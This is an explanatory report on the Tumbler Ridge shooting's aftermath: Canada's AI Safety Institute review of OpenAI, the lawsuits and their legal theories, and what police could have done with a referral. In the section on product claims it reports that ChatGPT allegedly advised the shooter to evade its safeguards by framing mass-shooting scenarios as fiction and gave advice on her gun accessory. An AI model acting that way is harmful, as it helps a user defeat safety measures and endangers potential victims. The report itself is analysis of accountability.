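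The AI Safety Institute isn't independent of the government. Solomon told senators that the institute was working with OpenAI "as I've instructed them" and would report back to him. This is normal for a body that gives technical advice, but it lets the minister decide how much of the advice to publish. The review therefore doesn't guarantee a public explanation of what happened in June 2025 for the people in Tumbler Ridge who want one.

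The government's national AI strategy, launched in June 2026, promised the institute another $50 million. According to Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *Question Period Note* (2026), part of the money is for "transparency evaluations of AI models". The funding could pay for more staff with the right skills, but OpenAI could still refuse them access.

### What the review covers

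Solomon and his ministry have described the review's subject in several ways. One description, "OpenAI's model", could mean the AI itself or the company's way of dealing with dangerous users. BetaKit understood that the institute would examine the promised report on new detection systems, while Osman reported that Solomon wanted it to assess the new safety protocols. In April, Solomon told senators that the institute would look closely at OpenAI's systems so that the government could decide "what type of regulation would be best suited". He has not said that the institute would find out who decided not to report Van Rootselaar, or why.

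The institute could test the model to learn how ChatGPT answers someone who asks about guns, and examine the detection software to learn which conversations reach a reviewer. Neither step would explain the June decision not to report the shooter, because people made it after the software had flagged the account. Miller called the case "fundamentally a human error" at an event on April 30.

That description fits the first account, but the second may have been a software failure, since OpenAI has not said whether that account was ever flagged. The institute specializes in studying AI systems, so it is probably better equipped to investigate the missed second account than the disagreement among OpenAI's staff. To judge the staff's decision, it would need threat assessment specialists and access to the people involved.

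### How far the review has got

On April 10, at the Liberal Party's convention in Montreal, Solomon said the institute had gained access to all of OpenAI's "protocols" and was working on a report. "We will get accountability," he promised (Karadeglija, 2026, *Minister says AI safety institute now looking at OpenAI protocols*).

On April 30 he told reporters that the process wasn't finished after all and that the institute was still working out "the parameters of exactly what they're going to get from OpenAI". He indicated that the two sides were negotiating over sensitive information about algorithms. When asked about their progress, he said they were "probably a little beyond negotiating the info", according to Lethbridge News Now's *Ottawa will wait for OpenAI info on Tumbler Ridge before regulating* (2026).

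Solomon may have meant on April 10 that OpenAI had agreed in principle to share everything. But eight weeks after he announced the review, the institute and OpenAI had still not settled what the institute would see. "We don't understand what's in the black box of their enforcement threshold," he said. He also said that OpenAI had failed "by their own admission, to flag a threat". That goes further than anything the company has admitted, since its software did flag the account.

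The remarks of April 30 appear to be the latest official statement on the review's progress. As of December 5, 2026, neither Solomon nor the institute appears to have published a report, and it's unclear whether the institute has finished one. The institute's main web page listed no report on OpenAI in July.

The conversations Mother Jones described in September were new to Solomon, the minister who ordered the review. This is the one clue to what the institute had received by the autumn. Either OpenAI had not given it the conversations, or the institute had not described them to him. The RCMP investigation could explain either, and the institute may never have asked for the conversations if its task was limited to OpenAI's current systems.

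### What a review by consent can establish

The institute could still learn a good deal if OpenAI cooperates. With dated copies of the referral criteria, it could check whether the June account met the version in force before the shooting. It could run invented conversations through the detection software, or give OpenAI's reviewers old cases with the outcomes removed and see whether they reach the same decision. OpenAI's engineers may also explain more in a cooperative meeting than its lawyers would release in a dispute.

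The institute would find it much harder to establish that OpenAI had shown it everything. If the company handed over fifty cases in which it had contacted the police promptly, these would show that the rule sometimes works. But the institute also needs the cases that OpenAI flagged and did not report, and only OpenAI knows how many there are. The institute would do better to ask for a complete list of Canadian accounts banned for violence and choose cases from it at random, though it would still have to trust that the list was complete.

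The AI Safety Institute also could not search for missed threats on its own. Solomon told senators that "these companies" go through 2.5 billion messages a day, so any outside reviewer would depend on OpenAI's software and records to find the relevant ones. Privacy is another obstacle, because many of the people in those records will have done nothing dangerous and might object as strongly to a government office reading their conversations as to an unnecessary police referral. OpenAI could have good reasons to withhold some of the material.

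For these reasons, a critical report would be more convincing than a favorable one. A serious gap that the institute found in records OpenAI had chosen to share would probably be real, but a favorable report could miss problems in material the institute hadn't seen. Readers would need to know what the institute had asked for and what OpenAI had refused to provide.

Canada's privacy regulators have set firmer terms for OpenAI. The Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada and its provincial counterparts investigated ChatGPT under existing privacy laws and published their findings in May. OpenAI must send them quarterly reports until it has met all its commitments, according to Bronskill (2026). Solomon announced no comparable requirement for the promises he obtained in March. But legal powers don't always bring quick answers, as OpenAI's court challenge to the B.C. privacy commissioner's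 order shows.

### The argument over voluntary promises

Jean-Christophe Bélisle-Pipon (2026), an ethicist at Simon Fraser University in British Columbia, criticized Canada's response in March and contrasted it with what "durable governance" requires. Bélisle-Pipon's list of Altman's commitments to Solomon and Eby includes giving Canadian experts access to OpenAI's safety office, which went beyond Solomon's official statement.

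A promise made on a video call lasts only as long as the company wants to keep it or fears the consequences of breaking it, and both can change when an executive leaves or public attention moves on. The two sides may also remember the promise differently, as the accounts of the Canadian experts show. A published rule would apply to OpenAI's competitors too, and outsiders could check whether a company had followed it.

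On the day of O'Leary's letter, Taylor Owen, founding director of McGill University's Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy, objected to using the threat of regulation to make companies regulate themselves. "In my view, regulation is needed to ensure compliance, not to incentivize it," he told Osman. The ministers' threat to legislate works only while companies believe it, and each new promise from a company makes it easier for the government to put off the legislation.

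Taylor Owen belongs to the government's expert panel on online safety, which the Heritage Department reconvened that same day. Several members wanted the planned online harms law to cover AI platforms. One member, Heidi Tworek of the University of British Columbia, considered the tragedy predictable because generative AI was accelerating problems already familiar from social media. She argued that the government urgently needed to give platforms a legal duty to act responsibly.

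Solomon told senators that the government "will not rely simply on self-regulation", but also that "we have to get good information to make good law". On April 30 he said that "hard cases make bad laws" and that the government had to "first see what's in there before we can regulate".

This is a fair argument against writing a reporting threshold within weeks of a massacre. Ministers thinking only of Van Rootselaar might have set the threshold so low that the police received thousands of false alarms, and OpenAI had published no figures that ministers could use to estimate how many there would be.

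It's a weaker argument for waiting on this particular review. OpenAI was negotiating over what the institute would see, so the company had some control over the quality of the government's information and how long it took to arrive. Parliament also didn't need to know the right threshold before requiring companies to disclose the ones they already use.

The government moved more slowly than the ministers' threats in February had suggested. Asked about timing on March 11, Senator Pierre Moreau, who represents the government in the Senate, said "I cannot speculate on a specific timeline", according to the Senate of Canada's *Artificial Intelligence Regulations* (2026). At the end of April, the government still hadn't decided whether its online harms bill would cover chatbots. The June strategy made a general promise to modernize privacy and online safety laws, according to the Government of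 Canada's *Minister Solomon highlights Canada’s National Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (2026).

In September, Solomon told reporters that Ottawa was establishing a regulator with "the power to hold these big companies to account". The Canadian Press' *AI minister says solutions exist after Anthropic researcher quits over safety fears* (2026) connects the remark to his planned privacy legislation. A privacy regulator could penalize a company for misusing personal information, but it wouldn't necessarily have authority over when the company must call the police.

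### Meetings with other AI companies

Solomon said on February 27 that he would also meet other AI companies operating in Canada. He wanted a "consistent and clear approach to escalation, local coordination, and youth protection", according to *Minister to grill more AI companies over safety protocols after Tumbler Ridge* (Osman, 2026).

Solomon's talks with Anthropic are the most clearly documented. His staff met the company on April 13, and he met its senior leaders the next morning, before appearing in the Senate. He told senators that they had discussed protecting children, Anthropic's safety protocols and how it escalates cases. He called the talks "very productive" but reported no commitment from the company on referring users to the police.

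The senator who raised Anthropic was more interested in Claude Mythos, a model that can find weaknesses in computer systems and that the company had decided not to release publicly. He wanted to know whether Canadian agencies would get access to it to test their defenses. Canada was hoping for Anthropic's help while Solomon was questioning the company about its safety rules, which may have made it harder to press for concessions.

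It's unclear whether Solomon has had similar talks with Google, Meta or smaller companies. The government has had a voluntary code for advanced generative AI since 2023, which Solomon described as non-binding. He told senators that 48 organizations had signed it, including IBM, Telus and Cohere, though the June briefing gives 46. No company other than OpenAI is publicly known to have accepted the requests he made of Altman on March 4.

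## The lawsuits by families and by British Columbia

Unlike the Canadian AI Safety Institute, a court can order OpenAI to produce documents and its staff to testify. By November, 41 suits were before a federal judge in California, according to *OpenAI asks judge to throw out Tumbler Ridge shooting lawsuits* (McIntyre, 2026).

The plaintiffs accuse OpenAI of knowing that a user was dangerous and not reporting her to the police. They also accuse it of selling a chatbot that helped her. The accusations depend on different evidence and face different defenses, so a jury could accept one and reject the other.

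### Who has sued

The parents of Maya Gebala, the 12-year-old with the permanent brain injury, filed the first lawsuit on March 9 in the B.C. Supreme Court, the province's main trial court. They alleged that OpenAI knew the shooter was planning a mass attack, The Associated Press (2026) reported. At that point, the public evidence was little more than the Wall Street Journal's article and O'Leary's letter.

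Seven sets of plaintiffs, including Maya, sued OpenAI and Altman on April 29 in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. Their American law firm, Edelson (2026), lists claims for negligence, wrongful death, aiding and abetting, and product liability.

Thirty survivors filed their own complaints in California on September 2. Claims Journal's *OpenAI Faces New Lawsuits Linked to Shooting at Canadian School* (2026) describes them as teachers, students and a principal who were present during the attack. Those who weren't shot would have to prove psychological injury. California limits such claims by people who only saw others hurt, but these plaintiffs can argue that they were in danger themselves.

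Eby blamed OpenAI for the new suits, saying it had walked away from mediation, which he called inexcusable and disgraceful, according to The Canadian Press' *Eby blames OpenAI for new Tumbler Ridge lawsuits* (2026). It isn't clear what either side had offered. Eby also said the province would join the litigation as long as this didn't get in the families' way. The province sued less than three weeks later, and the local school district has also sued. These suits add up to 39, so at least two more must have followed by November.

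| Filed in 2026 | Plaintiffs | Court | What they allege or seek |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 9 | Parents of Maya Gebala | B.C. Supreme Court | OpenAI knew of a planned attack |
| April 29 | Seven sets of victims and relatives | Federal court, Northern District of California | Negligence, wrongful death, aiding and abetting, product liability |
| September 2 | Thirty survivors | Same | OpenAI chose not to warn the police, and ChatGPT induced the attack |
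| September 21 | British Columbia | Same | Recovery costs and a court order |
| By November | Local school district | Same | OpenAI should have warned the police |

### What the plaintiffs want

The families and survivors want damages. In April, CFJC Today estimated that the families would likely seek US$1 billion. That figure is a poor guide to what a jury might award, since nobody had yet proved any losses. Maya's claim is probably among the largest, because a child with a severe brain injury may need care for the rest of her life.

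British Columbia wants OpenAI to pay toward the province's recovery. According to Bot Mutiny, which gives no total, the claimed costs include mental health care and a replacement for the school, which is being demolished.

These costs may be harder to recover than the families' losses. American courts often refuse to let a government charge a wrongdoer for public services, reasoning that taxpayers fund them for emergencies like this. In 1983 the federal appeals court that covers California applied this rule against the city of Flagstaff, Arizona, which wanted a railway to pay for an evacuation. OpenAI could make the same argument about counseling. The province might do better under its own Health Care Costs Recovery Act, which lets it recover the cost of treating injured people from whoever wrongfully injured them. The province and the school district can't both collect for the same school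 building.

The province also wants a court order changing how OpenAI handles conversations that could lead to violence. To get one, it would have to persuade the judge that more harm is likely without it. Bot Mutiny reports that the province alleges Altman promised reforms and never followed through, despite the attorney general's efforts to engage. OpenAI did change its referral rule, however. When the province sued, Sharma was also still asking for voluntary changes. The News International quotes her as saying that OpenAI "still has an opportunity to demonstrate accountability".

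British Columbia may be seeking such an order in San Francisco partly because a U.S. court could block enforcement of a Canadian one, though the province has not publicly given this reason. In 2017 the Supreme Court of Canada upheld a B.C. court's order that Google remove a company's websites from its search results worldwide. Google then went to the federal court in Northern California, which blocked enforcement of the order in the United States.

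### The claim that OpenAI should have called the police

To win a negligence claim, a plaintiff must prove that OpenAI owed the victims a duty of care, that it failed to take reasonable care, that this failure caused the harm, and that the plaintiff suffered a loss. The parties are disputing the duty of care first because a judge can decide it before trial.

American law doesn't generally require people to protect a stranger from someone else. A person who overhears a murder plot and says nothing usually isn't liable, though they may deserve blame. California makes exceptions when the defendant helped create the danger or has a "special relationship" with the victim or the dangerous person. Its Supreme Court confirmed in *Brown v. USA Taekwondo* (2021) that a plaintiff must establish one of these exceptions before a court considers whether policy reasons, such as the burden on the defendant,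 weigh against a duty.

Mark Stacey, whose wife was killed at the school, argues that OpenAI had a special relationship with the shooter. In an October 29 filing, he cited a California case that requires psychotherapists to protect people their patients threaten, McIntyre reported. He argued that OpenAI owed a comparable duty because some users, including Van Rootselaar, treated ChatGPT much like a therapist. OpenAI and Altman replied on November 18 that neither they nor ChatGPT is a licensed psychotherapist under California law.

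That is true, but it doesn't defeat the argument, because California courts have recognized special relationships outside therapy. In 2018 the state's Supreme Court held that universities have such a relationship with their students in the classroom and must take reasonable care to protect them from foreseeable violence there. Stacey therefore only needs to show that OpenAI's position was similar enough.

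The comparison is weakest on scale, because a therapist meets patients in person and is trained to judge them, whereas OpenAI has hundreds of millions of users and its staff read very few of their conversations. But OpenAI had already picked out this user, and people had read what she wrote. The plaintiffs aren't claiming that it should have watched everyone equally closely. According to McIntyre, they allege that two employees who reviewed the account believed she posed a credible threat of serious physical harm and recommended contacting the Canadian authorities. A judge could recognize a duty limited to users whom the company has reviewed and found dangerous.

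Even a duty like that might not cover the people of Tumbler Ridge. California's rule for therapists mainly concerns threats against identifiable victims, and the target Follman reported from the first account was a famous mall.

The plaintiffs could also argue that OpenAI took on the task of protecting people when it set up its monitoring, then did it carelessly. A volunteer can generally be liable for such carelessness only if it increased the danger, someone relied on the volunteer's work, or the volunteer had taken over a duty that somebody else owed to the victims. No one in Tumbler Ridge knew that OpenAI had reviewed the account, so they could not have relied on the review.

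Making this kind of knowledge the test for liability would give companies a reason to have their reviewers read less, since they could be sued over what those reviewers read. A court could weaken that incentive by also holding companies responsible for dangers they should have noticed, but this would come much closer to a general duty to monitor private conversations.

OpenAI has made a similar defense in Florida, where a woman is suing it over the 2025 shooting at Florida State University. Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes* reports that the company argued it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn. That argument is harder to make in the Tumbler Ridge cases because OpenAI's staff knew the user had written about gun violence, though the company can still say they saw no sign of an attack on this school.

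If the judge finds a duty, a jury would have to decide whether OpenAI used reasonable care. Following its own referral threshold wouldn't necessarily protect the company, since the jury could find the threshold unreasonable. Failing to refer a case that met the threshold would be damaging evidence, though not proof of negligence, so the plaintiffs have good reason to want the reviewers' notes from June 2025.

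The plaintiffs would then have to show that a report would probably have prevented the shooting. Most of the evidence on that question concerns the Canadian police and the shooter's access to guns rather than events at OpenAI. The judge may not need to examine that evidence yet, because on a motion to dismiss she assumes that the plausible facts alleged in a complaint are true and decides whether the law would then allow the claim.

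### The claim that ChatGPT helped the shooter

Survivors also allege that ChatGPT induced Van Rootselaar to carry out the attack, according to The Guardian (2026). This claim does not depend on whether OpenAI had a duty to call anyone, because it concerns the company's own product. The plaintiffs' lead lawyer, Jay Edelson, contrasted ChatGPT with a search engine. "This is not someone typing into Google 'Where can I buy a gun?'" he said in Claims Journal.

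California has two main tests for a defective design. A product fails the first if it is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect. It fails the second if the design's risks outweigh its benefits, which courts usually judge by comparing it with a safer alternative. The law firm McGuireWoods (2025) describes both tests in discussing an earlier suit over a ChatGPT user's suicide. The alternatives proposed in that case included software that actually ends a dangerous conversation and a stronger procedure for passing on a crisis. The people shot in Tumbler Ridge don't need to have used ChatGPT to sue, because California lets injured bystanders sue over a defective product.

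The plaintiffs generally can't use OpenAI's October plan to let ChatGPT end some violent conversations as proof that the earlier design was defective. But if OpenAI disputed that the feature had been feasible, they could use the plan to show that it was.

OpenAI could reply that strict product liability covers things like cars and medicines and that a conversation isn't a product. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), two people who had relied on an encyclopedia ate poisonous mushrooms and needed liver transplants, but the federal appeals court for California refused to treat the book's information as a product. The families would therefore do better to challenge features OpenAI built, such as how ChatGPT handles repeated requests after a refusal, than the content of individual sentences. In 2025 a federal judge in Florida allowed design claims against the chatbot company Character.AI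 on roughly that basis.

Follman's reporting could help the plaintiffs. According to his account, cited by The Canadian Press, ChatGPT advised Van Rootselaar to get around its safeguards by presenting mass shooting scenarios as fictional or hypothetical. If the logs confirm this, OpenAI would find it hard to blame the failure of those safeguards only on a determined user. ChatGPT also reportedly praised her homemade gun accessory and later gave her advice on it, which could help the plaintiffs too.

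However bad ChatGPT's answers were, the plaintiffs would need to prove that they were a cause of the deaths in the February 10 attack. They could show that the shooter used the advice in the attack, or that months of encouragement made her more willing to kill. The first depends partly on whether she had the accessory with her, which is unclear from the published accounts. The second is harder to prove because she might have attacked anyway. The judge or jury would also have to decide whether her own choice to kill was so unforeseeable that OpenAI should not be legally responsible.

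The aiding and abetting claim is harder to prove. Under California law, the plaintiffs generally have to show that OpenAI actually knew of the wrong Van Rootselaar intended and gave her substantial assistance or encouragement. Her two accounts complicate this. The employees who read her messages in June 2025 knew the most about her, but the reported help with the accessory came in September, apparently on the second account, which nobody at OpenAI is known to have read. The plaintiffs might argue that OpenAI knows whatever ChatGPT processes. A judge is likely to be cautious about this argument, because it would mean that OpenAI knows of every crime any user mentions.

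In *Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023), the U.S. Supreme Court refused to hold social media companies liable for aiding a terrorist group's attack when they had mostly just failed to remove the group's posts. The case concerned a federal terrorism law, but the court drew on general principles of aiding and abetting. The ruling helps OpenAI against the argument that silence alone made it an accomplice, but helps much less if ChatGPT gave a shooter advice adapted to her weapon.

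### The claims against Altman

Under California law, Altman is liable only if he personally took part in the wrongdoing, such as by making the decision, directing it, or approving it while knowing enough about it. The plaintiffs allege that he and other leaders overruled staff who wanted to call the police, but they haven't publicly produced a document that shows this. If he first heard about Van Rootselaar after the shooting, the claim over the June decision should fail against him even if it succeeds against the company.

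Altman's apology doesn't identify who decided not to report the shooter to the police, so it doesn't show that he was personally involved. The product claims against him would also need evidence that he personally approved the design or knowingly accepted its dangers. He is an important witness whether or not he stays a defendant. Judges sometimes shield top executives from questioning when lower-ranking staff know the same facts, but that protection is harder to get for an executive who is being sued personally.

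### The First Amendment and Section 230

OpenAI argued in its November motion that "conversations with AI chatbots" deserve First Amendment protection. McIntyre reported that it compared them to books and video games. American courts have repeatedly refused to hold the makers of violent entertainment liable for crimes. After a student killed three classmates in Paducah, Kentucky, in 1997, the victims' parents sued companies behind video games, a film and websites he had used. A federal appeals court upheld the dismissal of their case.

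ChatGPT differs from those games because it wrote its answers for Van Rootselaar, in reply to what she had told it. The games' makers sold the same work to everyone and never learned what a particular teenager was thinking. The First Amendment also doesn't protect all speech that assists a crime. In *Rice v. Paladin Enterprises* (1997), another appeals court let the families of murder victims sue the publisher of a manual for contract killers. That publisher had conceded, for the purposes of the motion, that it intended to help criminals. OpenAI would not concede this, and it trains its models to refuse requests for help with crimes.

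It also isn't settled whether a chatbot's words count as anyone's speech. The Florida judge in the Character.AI case was not prepared to say that they do at an early stage. The company sought to appeal, and FIRE, an American free-speech group, supported it in its *Proposed Amicus Brief in Support of Appeal* (2025). More broadly, FIRE is concerned that the threat of damages can endanger free speech just as government regulation can. A company afraid of lawsuits might stop its chatbot from discussing violence with novelists and historians. In the Florida State University litigation, a widow has replied that OpenAI can't use the First Amendment to shield its conduct, according to Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*.

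The alleged failure to call the police is better described as "conduct" than ChatGPT's answers are. OpenAI's leaders weren't publishing anything when they decided not to contact the RCMP, so a comparison with books does little to rebut that claim.

Section 230 is another possible defense. Congress passed this law in 1996 to protect online services from suits over what their users post. Under it, courts cannot treat a service as the publisher or speaker of information from "another information content provider". If a user posts a threat on Facebook, Section 230 generally prevents the victim from suing Meta for publishing it.

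Section 230 defines a content provider as anyone responsible, "in whole or in part", for creating or developing the information. OpenAI's software composed the answers to Van Rootselaar's prompts. A company could argue that a chatbot only rearranges what it learned from other people's writing, at the user's request, but that seems strained when the answer is new text about a photo the user has just uploaded. Ron Wyden and Chris Cox, the two members of Congress who drafted the law, have said that it doesn't cover text from generative AI. Justice Neil Gorsuch suggested the same during a Supreme Court hearing in 2023, but the court has not ruled on the question.

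OpenAI would also have trouble combining this defense with some versions of its First Amendment argument. If ChatGPT's answers are OpenAI's own speech, they don't come from another provider. OpenAI could avoid the contradiction by relying on users' right to receive information, as Character.AI did in part of its case.

Section 230 is also a poor defense against the claim that OpenAI should have called the police. In *Doe v. Internet Brands* (2016), a woman sued the owner of a modeling website for not warning users about two men who used it to find victims to drug and rape. The federal appeals court for California allowed the suit because the website could have given a warning without removing or changing anything a user had posted. The cases differ in that Internet Brands learned about the men from outside the site, while OpenAI learned about Van Rootselaar from her own messages. But a call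 to the RCMP wouldn't have required OpenAI to remove or edit any content either.

### California or British Columbia

Before contesting the claims themselves, OpenAI asked the court to send the cases to Canada. American judges can dismiss a suit when a foreign court would be much more convenient and could provide an adequate remedy. MLex's *OpenAI argues Tumbler Ridge shooting lawsuits belong in Canada* (2026) covered the request on September 2, the day the thirty survivors sued. Weichel's *OpenAI asks U.S. court to dismiss Tumbler Ridge mass shooting lawsuits* (2026) reported that OpenAI had filed dozens of such motions by September 18.

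OpenAI argues that much of the evidence on causation is in British Columbia and that a California court can't compel police officers, mental health providers, school officials and other witnesses there to appear. It also says a B.C. court should handle questions about the province's policing, mental health treatment, gun regulation and schools. The plaintiffs answered on November 5 that nearly everyone involved in reviewing the account was based in California, McIntyre reported.

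Both descriptions can be accurate because the evidence is in two places. Most of the people who know why OpenAI didn't report the shooter, and how it designed ChatGPT, are in California, while most of those who know what the police would have done with a report are in British Columbia. OpenAI's preferred court would be closer to the evidence about other institutions' failures than to the evidence about OpenAI's own.

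The province's decision to sue has weakened OpenAI's point about access to evidence. As a plaintiff, British Columbia must hand over relevant records it controls and can bring its own officials to California. It has no such control over the RCMP, a federal force. An American court could ask a Canadian court to obtain evidence from RCMP officers, but this is slower than a subpoena.

Money is another reason for the disagreement. The plaintiffs argued that B.C.'s wrongful-death rules could leave some families with little more than funeral costs, because the law compensates relatives mainly for financial losses and parents seldom depend on a 12-year-old for income. Canadian courts also cap damages for pain and suffering, but not for future care, which would be the largest part of a claim like Maya's.

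This gives the families a sympathetic reason to prefer California, but perhaps not a strong legal one. In *Piper Aircraft v. Reyno* (1981), the U.S. Supreme Court sent a case over a plane crash in Scotland to the Scottish courts, even though Scottish law was less favorable to the victims' families. It held that less favorable law should ordinarily count for little unless the foreign remedy is so poor that it amounts to no remedy. It also gave less weight to a foreign plaintiff's choice of an American court. Maya's parents had also sued in British Columbia first, which makes it harder to argue that a court there can't hear such a case.

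OpenAI took a different position on Canadian courts when Canadian news publishers sued it in Ontario for copying their articles to train ChatGPT. It argued that an American court should hear the case. The Ontario Court of Appeal rejected its appeal in November, according to The Canadian Press' *Court allows news publishers' copyright lawsuit against OpenAI to go ahead* (2026). The two positions don't strictly contradict each other, since the shooting happened in Canada and the training may not have, but they suggest that OpenAI has no general preference for settling Canadian disputes in Canada. The publishers suing it include The Canadian Press, CBC and the owners of several newspapers that have covered Tumbler Ridge. Much of the Canadian reporting on the lawsuits over the shooting therefore comes from companies that are also suing OpenAI.

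The claim that OpenAI should have called the police could survive a move to British Columbia. Canadian courts, like California's, generally don't require people to protect strangers from others, but they make exceptions. The product claims would change more, because Canada's common-law provinces don't apply California's strict liability for defective products. The families would have to show that OpenAI was careless in designing ChatGPT, not just that the design was defective. Even if the cases stay in San Francisco, the judge could decide that B.C. law governs some of the claims, because where a case is heard doesn't settle which law applies.

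### Rulings and dates

The most important known ruling so far is Judge Corley's December 3 order on the chat logs, which concerns what the public may see rather than whether OpenAI is liable. She found that OpenAI and Altman had not given specific, compelling reasons to outweigh the public's usual access to court records. She also noted that the request had been pending for over a month and that nobody from British Columbia had claimed a privacy interest.

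The plaintiffs also wanted some material withheld, and Corley accepted their request to keep back tactical advice and instructions about explosives and other weapons. She refused to black out possible sexual content involving a minor, because she considered ChatGPT's responses to someone who had identified herself as a troubled minor "a central issue in these cases". Those responses allegedly included answers to requests for violent sexualized fantasies. Her wording shows that she thinks the cases concern ChatGPT's responses as well as OpenAI's decision not to call the police, but it doesn't show whether she thinks the law allows either claim.

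Another federal judge in California, Richard Seeborg, refused OpenAI's request to pause a wrongful-death suit over ChatGPT's role in a killing while related proceedings continue in state court, Daily Journal reported. He noted that a failure-to-warn claim depends on the specific risks a defendant knew about, which may differ between self-harm and harm to others. The Tumbler Ridge plaintiffs can point to a flag for violence, but Seeborg was deciding only whether to pause his case, and Corley doesn't have to follow him.

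The court is due to release most of the logs on December 8. The parties have until about December 17 to work out a narrow proposal for keeping the weapons material sealed. As of December 5, no trial date had been reported, nor any ruling on OpenAI's request to move the cases to Canada or its November motion to dismiss them. If Corley sends the cases to British Columbia, she won't need to decide whether OpenAI had a duty to warn, and the families who sued in San Francisco will have to start again in a Canadian court.

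## Whether a report to the police would have prevented the attack

Much of the evidence about what a report to the police would have achieved is in Canadian police, hospital and court files, most of which are still sealed or redacted. The public information shows roughly what the authorities knew about Van Rootselaar by June 2025, when OpenAI banned her first account, and what the law would have let them do with a report.

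### What the police and health services already knew

Van Rootselaar had a psychiatric crisis in 2023. She later wrote online that she had lost touch with reality after taking psychedelic mushrooms and had tried to burn the house down. A family friend confirmed that she had tried to set fire to a mattress. She spent weeks that year in treatment in Prince George, British Columbia.

Dwayne McDonald, the RCMP's commanding officer in British Columbia, said that officers had gone to the shooter's home several times over her mental health. They had apprehended her more than once for assessment under the province's Mental Health Act, Global News reported, and in some cases she went to hospital. The last visit was in the spring of 2025 and concerned self-harm, among other things. OpenAI's staff were reading her conversations within a few months of that visit, and there's no sign that either side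 knew of the other's concerns.

The police had also taken guns from the home about two years before the attack, but the lawful owner successfully petitioned for their return. Van Rootselaar's mother had a firearms licence. Van Rootselaar had held only a minor's licence, which lets a teenager borrow ordinary rifles and shotguns but not own them, and it expired in 2024. In August 2024, her mother posted a photo of about half a dozen long guns in a cabinet, according to paNOW's *Mother of Tumbler Ridge shooter posted photo of several long guns* (2026).

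CTV News noted that McDonald didn't say when the police returned the guns they had seized, but a relative told The Globe and Mail that it was roughly a month before the shooting. If the relative is right, the police still had those guns in June 2025, and the ones in the photo were either different guns or ones the police had not yet taken.

A return in January 2026 would also be hard to explain. Dan Jones, a retired Edmonton police officer who teaches justice studies, told Global News that an owner might get guns back by showing that the troubled person was properly medicated and had gone a couple of years without incidents. The police had been at the house over self-harm less than a year before that January. Jerry Steele, a Vancouver defence lawyer, said people very rarely get seized guns back, particularly in cases involving young people. Global News' *Calls for more information on mental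 health, gun history* (2026) reported that sealed court documents could explain both the seizure and the return.

### Whether the police had once held the murder weapon

The day after the attack, the RCMP's *Tumbler Ridge fatal shootings* (2026) described the two weapons from the school as a long gun and a "modified handgun". Two days later, B.C. RCMP called the "modified handgun" a modified rifle. It also said the police had never seized the main weapon used at the school or the shotgun they believed Van Rootselaar had used at home. They didn't know where the main weapon had come from.

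The Canadian Press' *FBI documents on Tumbler Ridge murders reveal gaps in Canadian gun control* (2026) reports that an FBI complaint made public in October quotes chats in which Van Rootselaar allegedly wrote of carrying out her "plan" with an SKS that the police had confiscated and then returned. The SKS is a semi-automatic rifle still legal in Canada. On November 24, Global News' *Court filing claims RCMP allegedly returned gun later used in Tumbler Ridge* (2026) reported a further claim, made in a court filing, that the RCMP had returned a gun later used in the shooting.

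The February statement may have been wrong. The police had already corrected themselves once about the type of weapon, and ordinary rifles don't have to be registered in Canada, which makes their history harder to trace. A modified rifle might also be hard to match to an old seizure record. Both accounts could also be true, if the returned gun was the second of the two weapons at the school. The chats show only which gun Van Rootselaar said she meant to use.

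No Canadian authority appears to have determined whether a report to the police would have prevented the attack. In September the RCMP's commissioner was still withholding details because the investigation was active (The Canadian Press, *RCMP boss Duheme says it's still too soon to release details*, 2026). In October the public safety minister, Gary Anandasangaree, said it would be "irresponsible" to disclose them.

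If the shooter used a gun that the police had seized and returned, a report from OpenAI could have given them a reason to keep it or seize it again. If they had never seized the gun, they may not have known it existed and would have had to search for it. Bryant, the American accused of conspiring with Van Rootselaar, told officers that the shooter stole guns and ammunition from the family's safe and hid them in her room, according to The Canadian Press' *FBI depicts Tumbler Ridge shooter's guns, including 'SKS' once confiscated by RCMP* (2026). A search of her room might have found them, but only if it took place after she had moved them there.

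### What officers could have done with a report in June 2025

The RCMP could have responded to a referral in several ways, each with its own legal test.

| Possible step | Legal test | How long the effect lasts |
|---|---|---|
| Welfare visit | None for knocking and asking to talk. To force entry, officers need reason to believe that someone's life or safety is in danger | One visit, unless officers follow up |
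| Mental health apprehension | The person apparently has a mental disorder and is acting in a way likely to endanger herself or others | Up to 48 hours on one doctor's certificate, or a renewable month on two |
| Search for and seizure of guns | Reasonable grounds to believe that the person has a weapon and that this is unsafe for her or anyone else | Until a judge decides what happens to the guns |
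| Firearms prohibition | A judge accepts that it would be unsafe for the person to have guns | Up to 30 days for an emergency order, up to five years for a full one |

A welfare visit would have been the easiest step. Officers could have asked Van Rootselaar's mother who had access to the gun safe. She would not have had to answer, but she might have if she was worried. Lawyers and firearms instructors told Global News that the police may seize guns if the owner stores them improperly or if someone in the household without a licence can get into the safe. Van Rootselaar no longer had a licence, so her mother's answer could have led to a seizure without any proof that Van Rootselaar was planning an attack.

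Apprehending her would have been harder to justify. British Columbia's Mental Health Act lets officers rely on information they receive as well as what they see, so they could have considered the conversations. But the Act requires that the person is acting dangerously, and she might not have met that test if she was calm when officers arrived some days after she wrote the violent scenarios. If they had apprehended her, a doctor would still have had to agree to keep her in hospital.

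The firearms test seems to fit best, because it concerns safety and doesn't require a crime. Under section 117.04 of the Criminal Code, officers can get a warrant to search for and seize weapons, or act without one if the danger makes waiting impracticable. They must then take the seizure to a judge within 30 days. Violent scenarios written over several days might not have been enough on their own. Together with a fire, hospital stays and recent self-harm, they would probably have made a reasonably strong warrant application, provided the police had reason to think that Van Rootselaar could get hold of a gun.

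The guns in the cabinet apparently belonged to Van Rootselaar's mother, so an order prohibiting Van Rootselaar from having guns would not automatically have removed them. Under a law Parliament passed in 2023, a court can order someone who lives with a prohibited person to store their guns elsewhere for up to 30 days, and it can consider a longer order after that.

Most of these measures would have expired long before the attack, which came eight months later. To prevent it, an officer's visit, a month in hospital or an emergency order in the summer of 2025 would have had to lead to a lasting change, such as in her treatment or where the family kept its guns. Only a full prohibition, backed by an order about her mother's guns, would still have been in force in February.

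A referral would also have had to reach the right officers. After the attack, the RCMP did not learn that OpenAI had found two accounts until the FBI told it on February 15, according to CJDC-TV's *Unsealed Tumbler Ridge documents highlight police response, investigation* (2026). A referral in June 2025 might also have gone through the FBI.

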